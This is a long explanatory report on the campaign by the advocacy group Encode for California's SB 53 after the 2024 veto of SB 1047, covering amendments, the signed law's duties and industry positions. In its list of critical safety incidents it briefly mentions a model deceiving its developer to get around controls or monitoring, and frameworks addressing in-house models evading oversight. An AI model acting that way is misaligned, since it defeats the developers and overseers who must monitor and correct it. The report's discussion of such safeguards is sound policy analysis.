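# Encode's campaign for California's SB 53 after the veto of SB 1047

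## The 2024 veto of SB 1047 and the lessons Encode's campaign drew from it

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill. Both bills dealt with frontier models, the general-purpose AI systems that take the most computing power to train. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote both bills, and Encode, a small advocacy group with roots in youth activism, sponsored them.

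According to Encode, Sneha Revanur founded the group in July 2020, while still in high school. She was 15, and the group was called Encode Justice. She first worried that courts and other institutions would hand decisions to biased or unreliable algorithms. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs a podcast on global problems, Revanur said she had doubted that AI would become very capable until ChatGPT came out in her first year of college. Encode changed both its focus and its methods. It began with unpaid student volunteers, whose energy Revanur found hard to turn into political results, and became a professional lobbying operation. Encode now lists a staff of ten. It is funded by individual donors and foundations, including the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and refuses money from corporations and from executives at top AI companies.

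In California the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a sponsor is an outside organisation that champions the bill and often helps to draft it. Revanur said sponsors help settle a bill's details, a role advocacy groups in other states seldom have, though Wiener still made the decisions on both bills. SB 1047 had three sponsors: Encode Justice, the progressive group Economic Security California Action, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying affiliate of a technical research organisation. Nathan Calvin, then the Fund's senior policy counsel, told 80,000 Hours in August 2024 that Wiener had published an outline and wanted organisations to help turn it into a full bill, and that the three sponsors supplied the technical detail.

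Sunny Gandhi led Encode's part of the work on SB 1047, according to a Tech Policy Press profile. Revanur testified on the bill in April and June 2024, according to CalMatters. In a 2024 opinion piece, *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point*, Gandhi responded to the claim that regulation would hurt innovation. After the veto, Nathan Calvin, one of the people who had shaped SB 1047, joined Encode in time for the second campaign. Encode's biography of him lists him as vice president of state affairs and general counsel.

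### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. No model met that description in August 2024. The fullest official summary of the bill is *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that compares SB 1047 with SB 53.

Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol covering cybersecurity, reasonable measures against "critical harm" (mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage), and the ability to shut the whole model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable such harm, keep the results, and put safeguards in place. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would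 have checked compliance every year, and a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have issued guidance, set auditing standards, and updated the definition of a covered model.

Penalties would have required harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A first offence could have cost a developer up to 10% of the price of the computing used to train the model, and a repeat offence up to 30%, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the $100 million threshold. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model. The two remaining parts drew much less criticism. One protected employees who reported violations, and the other planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

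Calvin called the bill "remarkably modest". It had no licensing, no government testing and no strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was. It required developers to take "reasonable care", a phrase from ordinary negligence law. Kohler and Klaus (2024) agreed on the legal point in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*. They argued that AI developers already owed the public reasonable care under the common law, so the bill mostly spelled out how to meet an existing duty while widening the state's power to act before harm occurred.

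Opponents of SB 1047 said it rested on alarmist fantasies, would cripple open-source development and intruded on the federal government's responsibility for national security. According to Calvin, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was the loudest opponent, while Google and the technology trade associations worked more quietly. Some opponents claimed the bill would send startup founders to prison, a claim that grew out of an early clause requiring developers to file statements under penalty of perjury. Wiener later removed that clause, dropped a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division, and amended the bill's treatment of open-source models. Calvin noticed that the opposition got louder as the bill got weaker. He thought opponents wanted to stop all regulation of AI models at the first attempt, whatever a particular bill contained.

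### The veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account draws on anonymous supporters of the bill. Polls showed majority support for the bill, though the size of the majority depended on the wording. The sponsors cited 77% support among voters, while a poll that supporters and opponents worded together found 62% for and 25% against.

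In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for rejecting the bill. First, he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Second, he objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether the setting was high-risk or the data sensitive. Third, he wanted regulation to follow from "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which he thought SB 1047 lacked.

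Much of the message, however, reads as an invitation to try again. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors must face severe, enforceable consequences. He raised no objection to liability, audits or the shutdown requirement. He accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not, and he promised to work with the legislature on a new approach. That day he also announced a group of experts to advise him.

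Wiener rejected Newsom's reasoning. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a release from his office, he summarized the governor's criticism as saying that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and complained that Newsom's office had not raised these objections while there was still time to amend it. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the influence of a rich industry. Astral Codex Ten went further and named investors with long ties to Newsom, above all Ron Conway, a donor who had helped him survive a recall campaign in 2021. This is the losing side's account, and it cites no named source. But the reason for the veto mattered to anyone planning a second bill, which would have to address the veto message if it gave Newsom's real reasons, or give lobbyists fewer grounds for opposition if they had decided the outcome.

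### From the veto to the bill of July 2025

In *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast conversation with Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, Wiener recalled that he started SB 53 with the two least controversial pieces of SB 1047, CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, and said he would consider adding more after the governor's experts reported. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0. Just after the veto, the policy analyst Dean Ball had made a similar suggestion, later reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, to split SB 1047 into pieces and seek agreement on audits, whistleblowers or transparency one at a time. Wiener did not credit Ball with the idea, and may well have arrived at it on his own because he was waiting for the experts' report.

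Meanwhile, Republicans in Congress included a moratorium in their 2025 budget bill that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years. This federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, would have stopped SB 53 whatever the bill said. Encode (2025) reported that it had led five open letters against the moratorium in six weeks, speaking for more than 150 organisations and more than 850 parents. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium in early July.

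Encode calls its part in that result "instrumental". The margin was 98 votes, so no single group can show that it decided the outcome, but the fight gave Encode a far broader set of allies than AI safety usually attracts. Revanur listed socially conservative groups, mothers whose children had died after using AI companions, and singers in Nashville who feared voice cloning. She observed that people who want very different things will unite more readily against a common enemy than behind a common proposal. She credited her colleague Adam (evidently Adam Billen, now Encode's co-executive director) with holding the alliance together through monthly calls with hundreds of allies. The calls had to continue because preemption "keeps coming back", as Wiener told The New Republic after a later attempt.

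The governor's expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published its final report on 17 June 2025. Its leaders were the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Wiener regarded two of the panel as opponents of SB 1047 and one as more sympathetic. Li had written publicly against the bill.

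The group promoted a principle it called "trust, but verify", under which developers choose their own safety practices but disclose enough for others to check them. It endorsed no particular legislation. Eight months earlier, Kohler and Klaus had used almost the same words to describe the part of SB 1047 they most wanted future bills to keep. The experts reasoned that AI companies know more than anyone else about the risks of their own models, and recalled how tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about lung cancer. They therefore favoured independent evaluation of safety practices, publication of risk assessments and the measures taken in response, and a system for reporting harmful incidents that would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. They also suggested that whistleblower protection might extend to dangerous conduct that breaks no law, such as releasing a model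 in defiance of the company's own safety policy.

Three weeks later, on 9 July, Wiener expanded SB 53 to match. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the new version required large developers to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with redactions to protect intellectual property, and to report the most serious safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. It kept CalCompute and the whistleblower provisions. The sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, a newer policy group. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Calvin's former employer, was no longer a sponsor.

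### What the campaign said it had learned

Wiener and Revanur gave their fullest accounts of the lessons after SB 53 became law, Wiener in October 2025 and Revanur in May 2026, so hindsight may have made the plan look neater than it was. The July 2025 announcements are a useful check because the sponsors wrote them before anyone knew whether the approach would work.

One lesson was to build on the governor's own report. Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for lacking an empirical basis. Wiener thought the charge "patently absurd", but instead of spending 2025 arguing about it, he waited for experts Newsom had chosen and wrote their recommendations into the bill. The sponsors stressed the connection in July. Calvin said the bill "builds off the Working Group's insights", and Olle called the group "Gov. Newsom's AI commission". After the outcome, Revanur described the group's recommendations on transparency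 and whistleblowers as the "core bones" of SB 53. The approach also let opponents quote the same report, and the trade associations did so wherever the bill departed from it.

**Require disclosure and drop liability.** Wiener told Frazier and Rozenshtein that SB 1047 was a liability law, under which a company that skipped safety testing was legally exposed if something went wrong. "That didn't fly," he said. SB 53 was to be a transparency law, which leaves the choice of safety measures to the company and relies largely on public embarrassment to discipline one that chooses badly. Revanur drew the same conclusion from the politics. She pointed out that SB 1047 did not even propose strict liability, yet the word's presence in the debate seemed "politically toxic".

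The sponsors learned to drop liability from the opposition, not from Newsom's message, which had not mentioned liability and had asked for severe consequences. They also gave up less than it might seem, since Calvin, Kohler and Klaus all concluded that a victim of a careless AI company can still sue under ordinary negligence law. But California lost the means to step in early, through penalties for an imminent threat and a ban on releasing a dangerous model. The shutdown requirement and the new board were dropped as well. Neither Wiener nor Revanur explained these omissions one by one. It is a fairly safe inference from the text that they reflect the same lesson, because each provision would have let the state overrule a company's own judgment about safety.

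One lesson was to turn existing voluntary commitments into law. The leading developers had promised at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to test their models for serious risks. Revanur described a "pipeline" that Encode had found very effective, which was to find something a few labs already do by choice and then write it into law for the whole industry. The July announcement likewise named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose promises SB 53 would make binding.

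It is doubtful that this was a lesson of the veto, because the sponsors had said the same about SB 1047. In August 2024 Calvin described that bill as "taking those voluntary commitments and actually instantiating them into law". The argument failed to win the companies over, and a year later Wiener still sounded exasperated that the labs had made public pledges and then hated the statute. The two bills differed in how much of the promise they would make law. SB 1047 would have let the state judge whether a developer's testing and precautions were good enough, whereas SB 53 asked the developer to publish its precautions and, in the final version, to follow them. A company that already published a safety policy would find SB 53 much harder to oppose.

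An obvious objection to SB 53 is that a law requiring what companies already do achieves little. Brookings judged that much of the law codifies practices the major companies already claim to follow, though it saw value in a level playing field. Calvin had warned in 2024 that technology executives who ask for regulation often want the rest of the industry held to their current practice, with each company certifying itself. Revanur conceded part of the point. She said the real victory was that states were building the capacity to regulate, rather than the safety plans themselves, and that states could use this capacity quickly if the risks grew and Washington did nothing. Her argument depends on California hiring people who can understand what the companies submit.

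One apparent lesson of the veto was to cover only the richest developers. SB 1047 had set its threshold by the cost of training, but its opponents still presented it as a threat to startups. In July, the sponsors of SB 53 stressed that it reached only "a small number of well-resourced companies", and by September its main duties fell on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Wiener spoke afterwards of a "lighter touch" for smaller firms. The bill's text and the 2024 fight over startups suggest that the revenue test was a lesson from the veto, but neither the sponsors nor Wiener presented it as one.

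The choice also conflicts with the first lesson. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 looked only at the biggest models and could miss dangerous small ones, and a revenue test narrows coverage further. The Working Group had cautioned against this kind of test in a passage that the trade associations quoted to Wiener: "Generic developer-level thresholds seem to be generally undesirable". Its example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built an influential model while still small. Such thresholds might also cover large companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. The sponsors followed the governor's experts on disclosure and whistleblowers but not on scope, where following them would have drawn smaller developers back into the debate. That makes sense if they thought the startups' objections had hurt SB 1047 more than the objections in Newsom's veto message.

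Revanur attributed all four choices to a broader idea she called sequencing. An advocate has to bring "the right things at the right time", she said, and asking for too much too early can set a cause back. She allowed that SB 1047 may have done some of that, but argued that its defeat also contributed to the later success by building the coalition, getting legislators used to the idea of regulating frontier AI, and leading Newsom to appoint the experts whose report became the new bill. The last effect is the easiest to verify, since Newsom announced the group on the day of the veto. The other two are harder to separate from events outside Sacramento. By 2025, new "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o3 had made legislators more anxious about AI. Revanur agreed that this helped, saying the win "wasn't an against-all-odds victory."

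## How SB 53 was narrowed in 2025 and what the signed law requires

After Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025, it was amended three more times before it passed. A committee toughened it in mid-July. Amendments on 29 August and 5 September then removed the audits the committee had added, and much else.

### From the July draft to the September rewrite

The 8 July draft applied to any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. Such a company would have had to publish its safety protocol, a transparency report with each new model, and its assessments of the risks from models it used in-house. The draft set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and left the size of the fines blank.

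On 16 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved the bill by 10 votes to 0, with amendments that Wiener had accepted. The most important amendment would have required each large developer, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own protocol. The auditor would also have noted any passage too vague to check compliance against, and sent a summary to the Attorney General. The committee compared companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. It chose 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

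The committee also wanted developers to publish their capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company considers a model dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. A developer would have had to tell the Attorney General the first time a model crossed one. A new revenue floor of $100 million excluded small startups from the bill, but lowering the casualty figure from 100 to 50 widened it. San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, dated the change in the casualty figure to 5 September, but the committee's July text already contains it.

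The July amendments filled in the fines with a sliding scale:

- up to $10,000 for an unknowing breach that endangered nobody, with 30 days to put a first one right
- up to $100,000 for a knowing breach that endangered nobody, or an unknowing one that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe
- up to $1 million for a knowing breach that created such a risk, and up to $10 million for a repeat

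The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills reach the floor. The committee voted 11 to 1 on 29 August to release SB 53 with amendments, which were added to the text on 2 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a copy of the official bill history. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) indicate that the audits were dropped at this stage. The rewrite of 5 September renamed the protocol a frontier AI framework and redirected incident reports from the Attorney General to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

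It is hard to date every cut or to say who asked for it. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists a dozen ways the bill had been narrowed since July "to address opposition concerns", but it does not separate the two rounds of cuts. Wiener told San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall many of the details, and his office said it could not answer questions about who had edited which lines.

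| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 after the July committee | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue floor | None, but training had to cost over $100 million | $100 million | $500 million for the main duties |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for a repeat | $1 million, or $10 million for a repeat of the gravest breach | $1 million per violation |
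| Casualty threshold | Mass casualties | More than 50 people (over 100 in the 8 July draft) | More than 50 people |
| Theft of model weights | Cybersecurity safeguards required before training | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| Contractors as whistleblowers | Protected | Protected if they work on catastrophic risk | Not protected |
| Assessments of in-house use | Ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk | Published | Confidential summary sent to the state |
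| Power to update definitions | Board of Frontier Models | Attorney General | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |

The cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million affected only repeat offences of the gravest kind. The maximum for a first such offence stayed at $1 million. The maximum for an innocent paperwork error rose from $10,000 to $1 million, though the fine must depend on the severity of the violation. The signed law also dropped the 30-day grace period.

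A less noticed change narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk. The July text covered models able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The signed text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), counts a cyberattack only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If criminals direct a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack probably falls outside the definition, however much damage it does. The harm must also come from a single incident, while the July text included a "scheme, or course of conduct". The signed definition also excludes risks from information that is already public in similar form and from lawful activity of the federal government.

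One late change made the bill stricter. The July version required developers to write, implement and publish their protocols. The signed law added the words "comply with" and made a developer's violation of its own framework a separate ground for a fine.

### What the signed law requires

The law defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. When the law passed, San Francisco Public Press counted five Bay Area companies above both thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

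Large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company approaches ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to recognise a dangerous model, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased models, and the risk that a model used in-house gets around oversight. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these topics, so a company that seldom uses outside assessors can apparently satisfy that item by describing its approach. Each company must review its framework every year. It can lower its own standards, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

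All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report only has to give the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. The July version of the bill would have required more, including the company's reasons for releasing the model, the limits of its assessments, and any constraints it had placed on outside testers.

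Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also bans companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

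Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
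- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Only the last kind of incident can occur before anyone is harmed. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the Office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary without company names.

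Models can be dangerous before their release, so large developers must also assess the ones they use internally. They send the Office a summary of these assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The July version would have required the companies to publish the assessments on their websites. The signed law keeps the summaries confidential, and within the Office only staff with a specific need may see them.

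The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not silence or punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that it has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employees need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to whoever reported a concern.

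Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties, and only against large frontier developers. The four grounds are failing to publish or send a required document, making a banned false statement, failing to report an incident, and breaking one's own framework. Causing a disaster is not a ground. San Francisco Public Press misread the law when it described the $1 million maximum as the penalty for causing a mass-casualty event and calculated a price of $20,000 per life. If a model contributed to 60 deaths but its developer had published a framework, followed it, told the truth and reported the incident on time, the developer would owe nothing under SB 53, though the victims could still sue for negligence. A developer that publishes a report late can be fined even if nobody was in danger.

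### Two worked examples

Suppose a company earned $200 million last year and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold. Under both July versions it would have been a "large developer" with every duty in the bill, and after the committee's amendments it would also have faced audits from 2030 and fines of up to $10 million. Under the signed law it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish only the short transparency report, and needs no framework, risk summaries, reports on internal use or anonymous channel. It must still report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblowers' rights. However, the penalty clause does not cover it, so the Attorney General could not fine it under SB 53 for hiding an incident. An employee who suffered retaliation could still sue. The company would become a large developer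 in the year after its revenue, combined with that of any affiliates, passed $500 million.

In the other example, hackers copy the weights of a frontier model, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, and nobody gets hurt. Under the July text, any unauthorised access to model weights was a critical safety incident, so the developer would have had 15 days to tell the Attorney General. Under the signed law, the developer must report the theft only if it results in death or injury, perhaps months later when someone uses the stolen copy to build a weapon. The state could still fine a large developer if the hackers got in because the developer had ignored the security practices in its own framework, but the state would first have to learn of the theft.

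Thomas Woodside, a machine learning expert at the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that a thief with full control of a model can remove its safeguards, or "train those away". Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute called the theft of weights a "huge, huge red flag" and pointed out that injuries come afterwards. Her objection is persuasive because authorities could use an early report to look for the stolen copy or warn likely targets, and a report made only after an injury comes too late for either.

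### Trust and verification

San Francisco Public Press asked whether the experts' "trust, but verify" had become "just 'trust'" in the final law. Without audits, no outsider has a duty to check that a company follows its framework. SB 53 also gives no official a routine right to see what a company has redacted, whereas SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted safety records. Companies must now follow whatever they write in their frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vaguely. The auditors required by the July version of the bill would have reported vague passages, but the signed law leaves that to journalists, researchers and, if a case ever reaches court, a judge.

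The bill also appropriated no money for enforcement. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not absorb the cost. That estimate included reviewing incident reports, a job later given to the Office of Emergency Services.

Woodside defends the law by calling disclosure "evidence-generating policy". He argued that nobody yet knows which harms AI will cause, so the state should first collect the information it needs to target later rules well. This works best for the frameworks and transparency reports, because they are public, every large developer must produce them, and anyone can compare one company's thresholds with another's. It works less well for incidents, because SB 53 mostly leaves out near misses. Newsom's experts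 had praised reporting systems in other industries for collecting near misses as well as actual harm. If no model hurts anyone for several years, the incident reports may show very little, even if companies have had several near misses.

The bill's early supporters complained most sharply about the whistleblower rules. The July version protected board members, corporate officers and contractors who worked on catastrophic risk, and it banned contracts that stopped outside firms from alerting the authorities. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September that the final text leaves out third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, told San Francisco Public Press that SB 53 was "nowhere near good enough" if California passed no other AI safety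 law.

Encode defended the narrower version. Sunny Gandhi said that if whistleblower protection covered too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies, and that Encode took the labs' worries about trade secrets seriously. That is a fair reason not to protect every disclosure by every employee, but a weaker one for excluding outside testers, whom companies already trust with sensitive access and hire to find dangers. With the audit requirement gone, these testers are also the closest remaining substitute for independent verification.

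Employees who qualify under SB 53's whistleblower chapter may report a danger before any harm occurs, and they may report any breach of the act. San Francisco Public Press reported that in most cases employees have protection only after someone has died or been injured, but the outlet appears to have mistaken the list of critical safety incidents for a list of what employees may report. In the whistleblower chapter, that list only helps define which employees qualify. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct, including violations of SB 53. The gap in protection is narrower than the outlet reported, but still serious. If a safety researcher warns that a model might kill ten people, and the company has broken no law, SB 53 does not protect that researcher, because ten deaths fall below the threshold for a catastrophe.

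The California Legislature acknowledged some of these limits in the law's findings. It wrote that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, and that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. From 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer, but only the Legislature can make those changes. The law also blocks cities and counties from enforcing rules they adopted on or after 1 January 2025 about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. CalCompute, the public computing cluster, survived only as a plan, and a 14-member group is to design it once the Legislature provides the money.

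The privacy committee approved the rewritten bill 12 to 1 on 11 September. The Assembly passed it 59 to 7 the next day, according to LegiScan, though San Francisco Public Press reported 57 to 7. The Senate had passed the early version unanimously in May, and on 13 September it accepted the Assembly's much longer text 29 to 8. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

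## Where AI companies and industry groups stood, and why the governor signed

In 2024 several of the biggest AI companies publicly opposed SB 1047 themselves. A year later most of them left the public argument over SB 53 to their trade associations, while Anthropic supported the bill. Wiener had tried to win the companies over, and according to Project Liberty, a technology advocacy organisation, he wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July 2025 to ask for their input.

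Legislative staff publish a list of groups that register a position on a California bill. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the final text on 11 September, its list showed Anthropic as a supporter and did not include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. The list is only a rough guide to where companies stood, since they can lobby without registering a position, and the committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions after the latest amendments. In early September, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that opponents were now complaining mostly in Wiener's office and less in opinion pieces.

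### The AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last amendments. It had been less supportive of SB 1047. According to *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, a survey posted on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic first registered as "support if amended". It later told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain.

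Anthropic (2025) said that SB 53 relied on disclosure and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It said the bill would also formalise what it and several rivals already did. The company feared that without a law, competition would tempt labs to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It would have preferred federal rules, but did not want to wait for Washington to agree on them.

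Anthropic hoped that later rules would require more detail about companies' tests and let regulators update the requirements. The recent amendments had cut the detail required and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions, so Anthropic probably had not asked for those changes in exchange for its support.

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 outright. In a letter of 21 August, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should handle risks such as biological weapons as a matter of national security. He warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and suggested that states concentrate on problems such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

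OpenAI's main public intervention in 2025 was a letter to Newsom from Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, dated 11 August. It did not mention SB 53. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat some frontier developers as already compliant with its rules. A developer would qualify by signing a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI models, or by making a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane argued that national bodies could run tests "that a state simply cannot do", and that inconsistent rules would help Chinese competitors. OpenAI (2025) publicised the letter the next day and warned of a "patchwork of state rules".

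OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models, so it would have qualified on either ground. Most of its rivals would have qualified too, because nearly every frontier company except Meta had signed the code, according to Transformer. The code requires companies to write safety frameworks and model documentation, but not to publish them in full. If Newsom had accepted the proposal, the public could have lost most of what SB 53 was meant to disclose. Lehane's concern about duplicate paperwork was reasonable, but California could have addressed it by letting companies publish the documents they had written for Europe.

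OpenAI got a small part of what it wanted. Under the signed law, the Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's if it is at least as strict. But signing a code or an agreement does not exempt a company from publishing a framework. Even so, Lehane later wrote that OpenAI had "worked to improve SB 53", and when Newsom signed the bill, the company welcomed "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *California signed a landmark AI safety law. What to know about SB53*.

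OpenAI never opposed SB 53 by name, but it asked for an exemption that would have removed most of the bill's force. Sources differ on whether this counts as opposition. Kwon said OpenAI did not oppose the bill. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* lists it as an opponent, while Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), a tracker by a group that supported SB 53, records "no public stance". By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California for more regulation, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

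The other large companies took little public part in the debate:

- **Meta** lobbied against SB 1047 and registered "concerns" about it. The Future of Life Institute found no public stance on SB 53, but Meta did comment once the legislature had passed it. A spokesman told TechCrunch that the company favoured balanced regulation and that "SB 53 is a step in that direction", with room for improvement, as TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* reported. After the signing Meta called the law "a positive step".
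- **Google** registered as "oppose unless amended" on SB 1047. It took no recorded position of its own on SB 53, though it belongs to two trade groups that fought the bill, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress.
- **xAI** took no public stance on SB 53. Its owner, Elon Musk, had endorsed SB 1047.
- **Microsoft** has no recorded position on SB 53. In 2024 it had sent lawmakers a long letter about SB 1047, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), which counted it among the bill's opponents.

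### The trade associations and investors

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association made the most detailed case against SB 53. They registered as "oppose unless amended", meaning they would drop their opposition in return for specific changes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed their joint letter, which responded to the text of 5 September. That text became law without further amendment, so Wiener met none of the letter's remaining requests, though he had already made concessions on some of the same points.

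| What the associations still wanted | How the text had changed since July |
|---|---|
| Coverage based on a model's risk, not the developer's size | Moved the other way: the revenue floor for the main duties rose from $100 million to $500 million |
| A clear statement that developers do not answer for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified | Still too unclear for the associations |
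| No duty to disclose trade secrets or sensitive security information | Partly met: public reports became shorter and summaries of in-house risks confidential, but companies must still justify redactions |
| Whistleblowing left to existing law | Partly met: contractors lost their protection, but the special rules for AI companies stayed |
| At least 60 days to correct errors, and enforcement only against material failures | Moved the other way: the 30-day grace period for some first breaches disappeared |

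Newsom's own experts agreed with the associations about company size, but the associations overstated the problem. They wrote that the bill covered powerful models only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue, although smaller frontier developers still had to publish a short report and disclose critical incidents. DeepSeek, the experts' example of a small but influential developer, was known for training with comparatively little computing power, so dropping the revenue test might not have brought it under the law.

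Industry also disagreed over whether SB 53 should cover smaller developers. The associations complained that the bill left them out, while Lehane urged Newsom to exempt them. Anthropic sided with the sponsors, arguing that smaller companies were less likely to build powerful models and should not face unnecessary burdens.

Wiener answered objections about trade secrets by saying that companies could publish their frameworks with redactions. The associations replied that a company should not have to disclose such information at all, and feared that hackers or foreign governments might steal the risk summaries held by the state. They quoted the Working Group's advice to be careful when disclosing "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities". This advice supports their case less than it seems to, because the Working Group accepted in the same passage that companies can safely publish general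 details, and the summaries go to the state in confidence. Anthropic, which would have to make these disclosures itself, said that publishing its safety research and tests "strengthens rather than weakens our work".

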